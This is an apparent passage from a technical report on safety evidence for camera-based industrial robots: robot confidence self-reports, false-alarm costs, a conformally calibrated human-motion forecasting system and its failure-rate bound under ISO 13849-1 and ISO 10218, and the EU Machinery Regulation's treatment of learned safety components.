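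Both methods predict whether the robot will finish its task, not whether it will hurt someone. If a robot delivers a part on time but hits a worker's elbow on the way, the run counts as a success unless the builder has defined hitting someone as a failure.

### How people respond to a robot's reports

*Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* tested whether such reports help operators. In an online study, 155 people guided a simulated robot across a small grid with obstacles, craters, and debris that threw the robot off course. They saw only the area near the robot and the parts it had already explored. At any time they could drive it themselves, let it drive or abandon the task. They lost bonus points for failing or abandoning the task, and fewer for each move they made themselves.

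Before some tasks, the robot reported its confidence on a five-step scale from "very bad" to "very good", based on 100 simulations. For some participants these reports were accurate, and for others they were random. The researchers measured how people divided the driving:

(robot's moves − person's moves) / (robot's moves + person's moves)

If the robot made 15 moves and the person 5, the result is 0.5.

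With accurate reports, people relied on the robot more when it was likely to succeed and drove more themselves when it was likely to fail. Teams also failed less often than without reports (p < 0.0001). The paper gives an effect size of 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, though its test statistic implies about 0.15. Some of the improvement may come from people giving up on hard tasks, because they abandoned more tasks when they had a report. The test also treated all tasks as independent although each person did several, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

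The reports changed people's behaviour more than their ratings of the robot's capability and reliability, which rose only slightly and not significantly (p = 0.06 and 0.25). When all the reports were analysed together, including the random ones, people tended to follow them whether or not they were accurate. A robot whose reports overstate its ability could therefore make people rely on it too much.

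On the grid, the robot waited while people decided what to do, and nobody could get hurt. It reported its confidence only once, before the task began. At a workbench, a confidence report from the start of the shift would not account for a camera that someone knocked later.

### The cost of false alarms

A monitor that makes ten checks a second and raises a false alarm in 1% of them will raise one every ten seconds on average. If each false alarm stops the robot for five seconds, and the checks pause while it is stopped, the robot spends a third of its time standing still.

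The builder can require several alarms before the robot stops. The next table assumes that false alarms are independent and that the monitor detects a real fault in 90% of checks. The extra distance is for the robot in the earlier example, which needs 26 centimetres more separation for each 0.1 seconds of delay.

| Rule for stopping | Average time to a false stop | Real faults detected within three checks | Extra distance, at least |
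|---|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 10 seconds | 99.9% | 0 cm |
| Two alarms in the last three checks | 9 minutes | 97% | 26 cm |
| Two alarms in a row | 17 minutes | 89% | 26 cm |
| Three alarms in a row | 28 hours | 73% | 52 cm |

The 28-hour figure depends heavily on false alarms being independent of one another. A reflection that confuses the camera in one image will probably confuse it in the next. If the chance that one false alarm immediately follows another is 50% instead of 1%, three in a row occur about every 80 seconds, even though the overall rate is still 1%. The builder therefore has to measure how long false alarms last on the real robot, as well as how often they occur.

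The robot can also respond in stages, by slowing down at the first alarm and stopping only if the alarm continues. Braking at 2 metres per second squared, it slows by 0.4 metres per second between the first and third checks. If the alarm was false, the robot has lost a fraction of a second. This works only if slowing down is safe and the robot can easily speed up again, which rules out a drone that has to land after every alarm.

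False alarms also affect how people treat real ones. If the monitor raises 2,880 false alarms in a shift with one real fault, a worker who checks every warning will find nothing wrong 2,880 times out of 2,881, and could reasonably stop checking. Israelsen and colleagues warn that people misuse or abandon autonomous systems when they can't tell what the systems' limits are. Participants in the grid study still followed random reports, but they did only a few short tasks, so the study can't show what they would have done after a month of false alarms.

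If the robot stopped only after three alarms in a row, and the errors were independent, about three quarters of the stops would be for real problems. The builder could then warn the worker only when they have to do something, and log the other alarms for maintenance. A message such as "Left camera blocked: move the carton" also gives the worker a way to fix the problem, unlike "Low confidence".

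## Measuring dangerous failures in a complete camera-based system

ISO 13849-1, the standard for safety-related machine controls, rates a safety function by its PFH_D and sorts the values into performance levels from a to e. Level d covers values from 10⁻⁷ to just under 10⁻⁶ per hour. Level d is the default for a robot's protective stop in the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2, according to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*. At the upper end of that range, 1,000 robots that each work 2,000 hours a year would have about two dangerous failures a year in total. The current edition of ISO 13849-1 uses the name PFH instead of PFH_D, with no technical consequences, according to *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a guide from DGUV, Germany's accident insurers.

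Thumm, Frei and colleagues worked out this figure for a system that watches a person with cameras and stops a robot arm before the two can touch.

### From image to stop

The evaluated version uses two cameras at 25 frames a second and works in five steps:

1. A neural network finds 13 joints of the body in each image and outputs a covariance for each.
2. The software triangulates each joint from the two views and converts the covariances to three dimensions. A sleeve that misleads the network in one view may mislead it in the other, so the software also uses the correlation between the two cameras' errors, estimated from recordings.
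3. A second network takes the last 50 poses, which cover two seconds, and forecasts the next ten, which cover 0.4 seconds.
4. Conformal prediction sizes a sphere around each joint at each of the ten moments, with a target of one miss in 10,000.
5. The software joins neighbouring spheres into capsules, adds the thickness of the body part, and passes the result to SARA shield, which lets the arm move only if it has a verified stop.

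To estimate where the person could be between two forecast moments, SARA shield takes the earlier sphere and increases its radius by 2 metres per second. For a moment 0.25 seconds ahead, it uses the sphere for 0.24 seconds and adds 2 centimetres to the radius. The same rule covers times after the forecast ends. If an arm needs half a second to stop, the radius of the last sphere has to grow by at least 20 centimetres, so the method saves the most space with arms that stop quickly.

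The whole calculation took a median of 66 milliseconds on a high-end graphics card. A new image arrives every 40 milliseconds, so the computer has to start on each image before it has finished the previous one. The researchers leave guarantees on computing time to future work, but a safety case needs them.

### Reusing the last trusted forecast

Two out-of-distribution (OOD) checks, one on the image and one on the sequence of poses, take more than two thirds of the computing time. Each check measures how strongly the network's output depends on aspects of its weights that the training data did not determine. The researchers set the thresholds so that about 10% of familiar inputs fail. An image without a person also fails, because the system assumes that exactly one person is present. The robot therefore responds the same way when a worker has gone to fetch a part as when the detector has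 missed a worker, which is sensible because it can't tell the two cases apart.

Each forecast needs 50 valid poses in a row, so one rejected image can make it unusable. Even if only 5% of images failed, independently of one another, 92.3% of forecasts would be unusable. The software therefore fills each gap with the pose that its current forecast predicted for that moment. It accepts a new forecast only if the pose sequence passes a separate check and the last three poses all come from trusted images. Otherwise it keeps the old forecast, moves it forward by one frame and marks the empty slot at the end as invalid. After ten failures in a row, or 0.4 seconds, every slot in the old forecast is invalid.

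The three-image rule prevents the network from relying only on its own output indefinitely. But up to 47 of the 50 poses can be earlier forecasts, and the second check may not flag a smooth invented movement. The researchers concede that they did not calibrate the spheres on reused forecasts. They argue that an old forecast is still more likely to resemble the calibration data than one based on a rejected image.

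In tests on recordings, requiring three trusted images instead of 50 reduced the share of frames with an invalid pose history by 24%, from 16.6% to 12.6%. The average forecast error rose by only 1.9%, to 55 millimetres, and the share of frames with a valid forecast rose from 68.7% to 74.7%. The gain is modest because failed checks evidently come in runs, and a 0.4-second forecast can't cover a long one. If 10% of images failed independently, 99.5% of the 50-frame histories would contain at least one failure, rather than 16.6%.

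The OOD checks were tested on easy cases. The image check separated the test images from pictures in a tiger-pose dataset with an AUC of 0.998, and the motion check separated real movements from the same poses in shuffled order with an AUC of 0.986. A worker in a bulky reflective coat resembles the training data far more than a tiger does, so these results are weak evidence of how well the checks would detect the unusual inputs that matter at a workbench.

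### How the hourly figure comes about

The calculation uses two events. F is a prediction failure, in which at least one joint leaves its sphere at one or more of the ten moments. D is a dangerous failure, in which the arm touches the person although the software had judged the movement safe. If every joint stays inside its sphere, a movement that passed the check can't lead to contact, so D can happen only if F does. This gives

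PFH_D ≤ N_h · P(F) · P(D | F)

where N_h is the number of safety checks per hour and the two probabilities are upper bounds. SARA shield checks every 4 milliseconds, which makes 900,000 checks an hour.

**The bound on prediction failures.** The researchers counted failures in recordings of a person who took no part in training or calibration. Successive forecasts share 49 of their 50 input poses, so they count N forecasts as a smaller number of cases:

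N_eff = N / (2L), with L = 1 + 2(ρ₁ + ρ₂ + …)

where ρ₁ is the correlation between failures one forecast apart, ρ₂ two apart, and so on. The extra factor of 2 is needed because they split each 50-hertz recording into two interleaved 25-hertz ones, so every movement appears twice.

Suppose 500 of 100,000 forecasts fail and L is 50. The effective sample is then 1,000 forecasts with 5 failures. At the study's confidence level, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 2.3%, compared with 0.6% without the correction. The study's own data gave a bound of 1.3%.

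Most prediction failures are harmless because the person is far from the arm. To estimate how often a failure would lead to dangerous contact, the researchers placed the failed forecasts at random positions and orientations around a simulated arm, at random points in a recorded pick-and-place movement. They did this 2.65 × 10¹¹ times and found four dangerous contacts. With 99.9995% confidence, the true average for that many placements is at most about 21.5 contacts, which gives an upper bound of 8.1 × 10⁻¹¹ dangerous contacts per placement.

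Multiplying the three numbers gives

900,000 × 0.013 × 8.1 × 10⁻¹¹ ≈ 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour.

Each of the two bounds holds with 99.9995% confidence, so both hold together with 99.999% confidence. Multiplying by 900,000 is conservative when one bad forecast affects several checks.

### What calibration changed

The next table compares four ways of sizing the spheres. The radii are calculated from the study's median volumes and exclude the thickness of the body.

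| Method | Median radius | Dangerous contacts | Bound on PFH_D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated last pose, then growth at 2 m/s | 55 cm | 0 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Conformal, separate factor for each joint and moment | 28 cm | 4 | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Conformal, one factor for all joints and moments | 46 cm | 0 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Gaussian formula without conformal calibration | 14 cm | 24,722 | 1.6 × 10⁻² |

The constant-speed model in the first row has a median volume 7.6 times that of the main method. The radius matters more for a robot that has to keep its distance, and the main method's is about half that of the constant-speed model. Without calibration, the spheres' width halves again, but the bound on the rate of dangerous failures rises to one in about 62 hours. This comparison is the study's clearest result because all the learned variants use the same networks, so the large difference in safety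 comes from how the software turns their output into spheres.

Given perfect input poses, the network's forecasts had a mean error of 69 millimetres at 0.4 seconds, while the best published method in the comparison reached 57. The researchers suggest this is because their network predicts only 13 joints instead of the usual 22. Calibration compensates for the less accurate forecasts by making the spheres larger.

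The main method's bound is only 5% below 10⁻⁶. With five dangerous contacts in the simulation instead of four, it would have been about 1.03 × 10⁻⁶, too high for level d. Much of the bound is statistical allowance, which more computing time would reduce. If the rate of four in 265 billion held over far more placements, the bound would approach 1.8 × 10⁻⁷. The single-factor version already has a wide margin, and its median radius is still smaller than the constant-speed model's. But its largest spheres are bigger, with a 95th-percentile radius of 1.15 metres compared with 0.92. A builder who cared more about the safety figure than about space would probably choose the single-factor version.

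### How far the test supports the claim

The researchers state that the 99.999% applies only to the test distribution. They trained on data from five people, calibrated on half of a sixth person's recordings, and tested on a seventh person. The change of person may be enough to explain why the spheres missed 1.6 in 10,000 joint positions rather than the intended 1.

Testing the system on one person can't establish how well it would work for others. If it works for one randomly chosen worker, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that it would fail for at most 95% of workers. The correction for overlapping forecasts accounts for similar moments in one person's movements, not for differences between people. The recordings also come from Human3.6M, a public dataset of actors performing everyday activities such as eating or phoning. None of the actors works beside a robot or reacts to one.

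The researchers removed all test data in which a body part moved faster than 2 metres per second, because the constant-speed model assumes that this never happens. This makes the comparison between the methods fair, but it also excludes the fast reaches that are hardest to forecast. Workers will still make such movements in a real workplace, for example when grabbing for a falling screw.

The 265 billion placements reuse the same 436 failed forecasts, about 600 million times each. This gives a precise estimate of how dangerous those failures are in random positions, but it adds no new human movement. Because the forecasts overlap, they may come from only a few dozen separate movements. If the forecast for the next person fails in a different way, such as by missing a lunge towards the arm, the share of failures that end in contact could be much higher, and the confidence figure doesn't allow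 for this.

How often people get in the robot's way matters just as much. In the simulation, the person was always within 10 metres of the robot but in its path for only 2.3 minutes of each hour. If a worker at a shared bench were in the path for 23 minutes of each hour, and the danger grew in proportion, the same number of placements would produce about 40 dangerous contacts and the bound would rise to more than 3 × 10⁻⁶. Even without a statistical allowance, the rate would be about 1.8 × 10⁻⁶, too high for level d. The researchers say that the chosen distribution should match the real workplace, so a builder has to repeat the simulation with positions recorded there.

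The OOD checks made no measurable difference to safety in this test. Filtering out the inputs they flagged removed 2 of the 436 prediction failures and none of the four dangerous contacts. This is unsurprising because the test images came from the same collection as the training images. Nearly all the failures therefore occurred on inputs that looked familiar, and the study can't show whether the checks would help with unfamiliar ones.

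Finally, the researchers connected the system to a real Franka arm. The arm stopped before the person could reach it in every test, but they don't report how many tests they ran. The real setup used one camera with a depth sensor instead of two ordinary cameras. The software rejected any pose containing a depth more than 0.8 metres from the median, so a 12-centimetre error at the wrist would pass this check. The bound of 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ therefore applies to the two-camera version in the recordings, not to the real setup.

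### Why one number isn't enough for level d

Thumm and colleagues call their bound necessary but not sufficient. ISO 13849-1 also requires a suitable control architecture, tests that detect faults, protection against failures with a common cause, and measures against systematic and software faults. Their system has a single channel without redundant hardware, so one fault can disable it.

The figure also covers different failures from a usual PFH_D, which engineers calculate from how often components fail dangerously, how many of those failures the automatic tests detect, and how the channels are arranged. The study counts how often working hardware produces a wrong forecast, and leaves out hardware faults such as a dead camera, a memory error in the graphics card or a loose cable. A complete figure would have to include both wrong forecasts and hardware faults.

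Bad forecasts are systematic failures, because the same image produces the same mistake every time. ELE Times' *The Revised Industrial Robot Safety Standard*, written by an ISO 10218 committee member who works at the chip maker Analog Devices, argues that systematic failures are a greater concern in complex technology than random hardware faults. DGUV reports that the current ISO 13849-1 calls for a functional safety plan to prevent systematic failures, but that its software section contains no specific requirements for artificial intelligence. A builder therefore can't learn from the standard how many people, coats or lighting conditions a test has to include.

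Under the 2011 edition of ISO 10218-1, a robot's safety functions needed level d in a Category 3 architecture, which keeps working after any single fault and usually has two channels. *New standards for industrial robots* (Ferraro, Freda and Pera, 2025) explains that the 2025 edition also accepts level d without Category 3 if the failure rate is below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. The camera system's main version meets neither condition, since it has one channel and the bound on its failure rate is more than twice that limit. The version with a single calibration factor would nominally meet the limit, but only for forecast errors.

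According to ELE Times, the committee agreed on the threshold after years of debate, and it corresponds to a demanding version of Category 2, a single channel with automatic tests. To reach it, the channel must average 62 years between dangerous failures, and the tests must detect 90% of those failures.

Category 2 also requires the tests to detect at least 60% of dangerous failures in every part of the channel. They must run either at least 100 times as often as the safety function is needed or immediately when it is needed. If workers make the robot stop 60 times an hour, the first option means a test at least every 0.6 seconds. The OOD checks run much more often than this, but they caught only 0.5% of the bad forecasts. Although the 60% refers to component faults, the gap shows that the checks can't serve as the main test of the forecast. Category 1, another single-channel design, depends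 on well-tried components, and the current standard rules out complex ones.

These demands apply to Class II, which includes most industrial robots. Class I is for arms that have at most 10 kilograms of moving parts and can't exceed 250 millimetres per second or 50 newtons. Ferraro and colleagues report that Class I safety functions need only level b, which a single channel without monitoring can reach. The application may still need a higher level, for example if a small, slow arm holds a sharp tool.

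A protective stop also depends on a safety controller and on the drives or brakes. The preferred method in ISO 13849-1 is to add the failure rates of such subsystems. If the cameras and networks account for 9.5 × 10⁻⁷, everything else must total less than 0.5 × 10⁻⁷ to stay under the level d limit of 10⁻⁶. With 0.2 × 10⁻⁷ for the controller and 0.8 × 10⁻⁷ for the drives, the total would be 1.05 × 10⁻⁶, so the stop would miss level d even though each part is below the limit.

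### What European law asks of learned safety functions

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, according to KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* (2024). Because it is a regulation, it applies directly in every member state, as the EU's workplace safety agency, EU-OSHA, explains. The EU listed the new ISO 10218 standards in its Official Journal on 7 September 2026 under the old Directive, so a robot that follows them is presumed to meet the Directive's requirements. A manufacturer who plans to sell robots after January 2027 should check whether the standards are also listed under the Regulation.

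The Regulation requires an outside assessment for six groups of products. *Regulation on machinery products*, the European Parliament's summary of the law, describes one group as safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning. It is unclear whether this wording covers the camera system, because its networks do not learn after installation. If "self-evolving" referred only to systems that keep learning, a manufacturer might avoid the outside assessment by freezing the weights.

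Intertek (2025), a certification company, reads the phrase more broadly, to include behaviour that evolved while a network was being trained. Most components based on machine learning would then fall under the stricter rules. This reading isn't binding, and Intertek has a commercial interest in it. But a builder who relies on the narrower reading risks a long delay if the authorities disagree, so it makes sense to plan for an outside assessment.

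The EU's AI Act was going to add its own requirements for high-risk systems, such as rules on data quality, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus took machinery out of that part of the Act. The amendment has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Machines with AI components now have to meet only the safety rules for their own sector, and Mondaq's *EU AI Act* adds that these are supposed to provide an equivalent level of protection. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, an opinion piece, objects that the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent rules for AI yet, and that the European Commission has until August 2028 to add them. Until it does, a manufacturer may have to obtain an outside assessment of a learned safety component without detailed criteria for that assessment.

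### The evidence still missing

A safety case for this camera system would have to begin by stating the conditions under which it applies. Pagliarani and colleagues want every safety claim to name the intended users, the task, the environment, the kinds of contact allowed, and any assumptions about training or protective equipment. Here, the conditions would include one person in view, no body part moving faster than 2 metres per second, and a limited time in the robot's path. The safety case would not apply if a second worker leaned over the bench.

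If 59 randomly chosen workers use the system without a problem, the builder can be 95% confident that it would cause problems for fewer than 5% of workers. Lowering that limit to 1% requires 299 workers without a problem. The sample has to reflect the people who will work with the system, including their clothes and gloves, and each person should do the actual job beside the moving arm. The calibration data should also come from many people, because one person's recordings can't show how much errors vary between people.

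With two cameras, a carton that blocks one view prevents proper triangulation. The tests should therefore hide each limb from one camera and then from both, for longer than the 0.4 seconds a stored forecast covers. Pagliarani and colleagues recommend trials that vary noise and occlusion and go beyond the conditions in the training data. The trials should also check that the robot picks the right fallback and stops being overcautious once the view is clear again.

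**Injected faults.** The builder should turn a camera by 2 degrees, delay its images, cover half its lens and cut its power while the robot works. Freezing the image is an especially useful test. The frozen image shows a familiar person in a normal posture, so nothing in it should trigger the image check, and the network would probably forecast that the person will stand still. A simple counter in each image would reveal the fault, but a learned OOD score might never detect it. According to DGUV, the specification of a safety function must include the permitted response time and the behaviour after a fault or a loss of power. Each test should compare the system's response with those requirements.

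A laser scanner with its own controller could act as a second channel and stop the arm if the cameras fail, as long as the scanner and cameras seldom miss the same person.

Counting accidents in the field takes too long to confirm a low failure rate. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 10⁻⁶ per hour, a fleet would have to run for 3 million hours without a dangerous failure, which is 1,500 years for one robot working 2,000 hours a year. Prediction misses, where a joint's measured position falls outside the sphere predicted for it, are far more frequent. With 13 joints, ten future moments per forecast and 25 forecasts a second, the robot can check 3,250 predictions a second against later measurements. At the intended miss rate, it should find a miss about every three seconds, so a doubling of the rate would soon become visible. This works only while the person is in view, and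 detecting a knocked camera still requires an occasional comparison with an independent sensor.

The robot should also store the images, scores and forecasts from the seconds before every unexpected stop or contact. In an example from Social Europe, a forklift's automatic brake fails to recognise a worker, and nobody can determine whether the sensors, the training data or the software caused the failure. Without such records, a manufacturer can't tell whether to replace one camera or recalibrate every robot it has sold.
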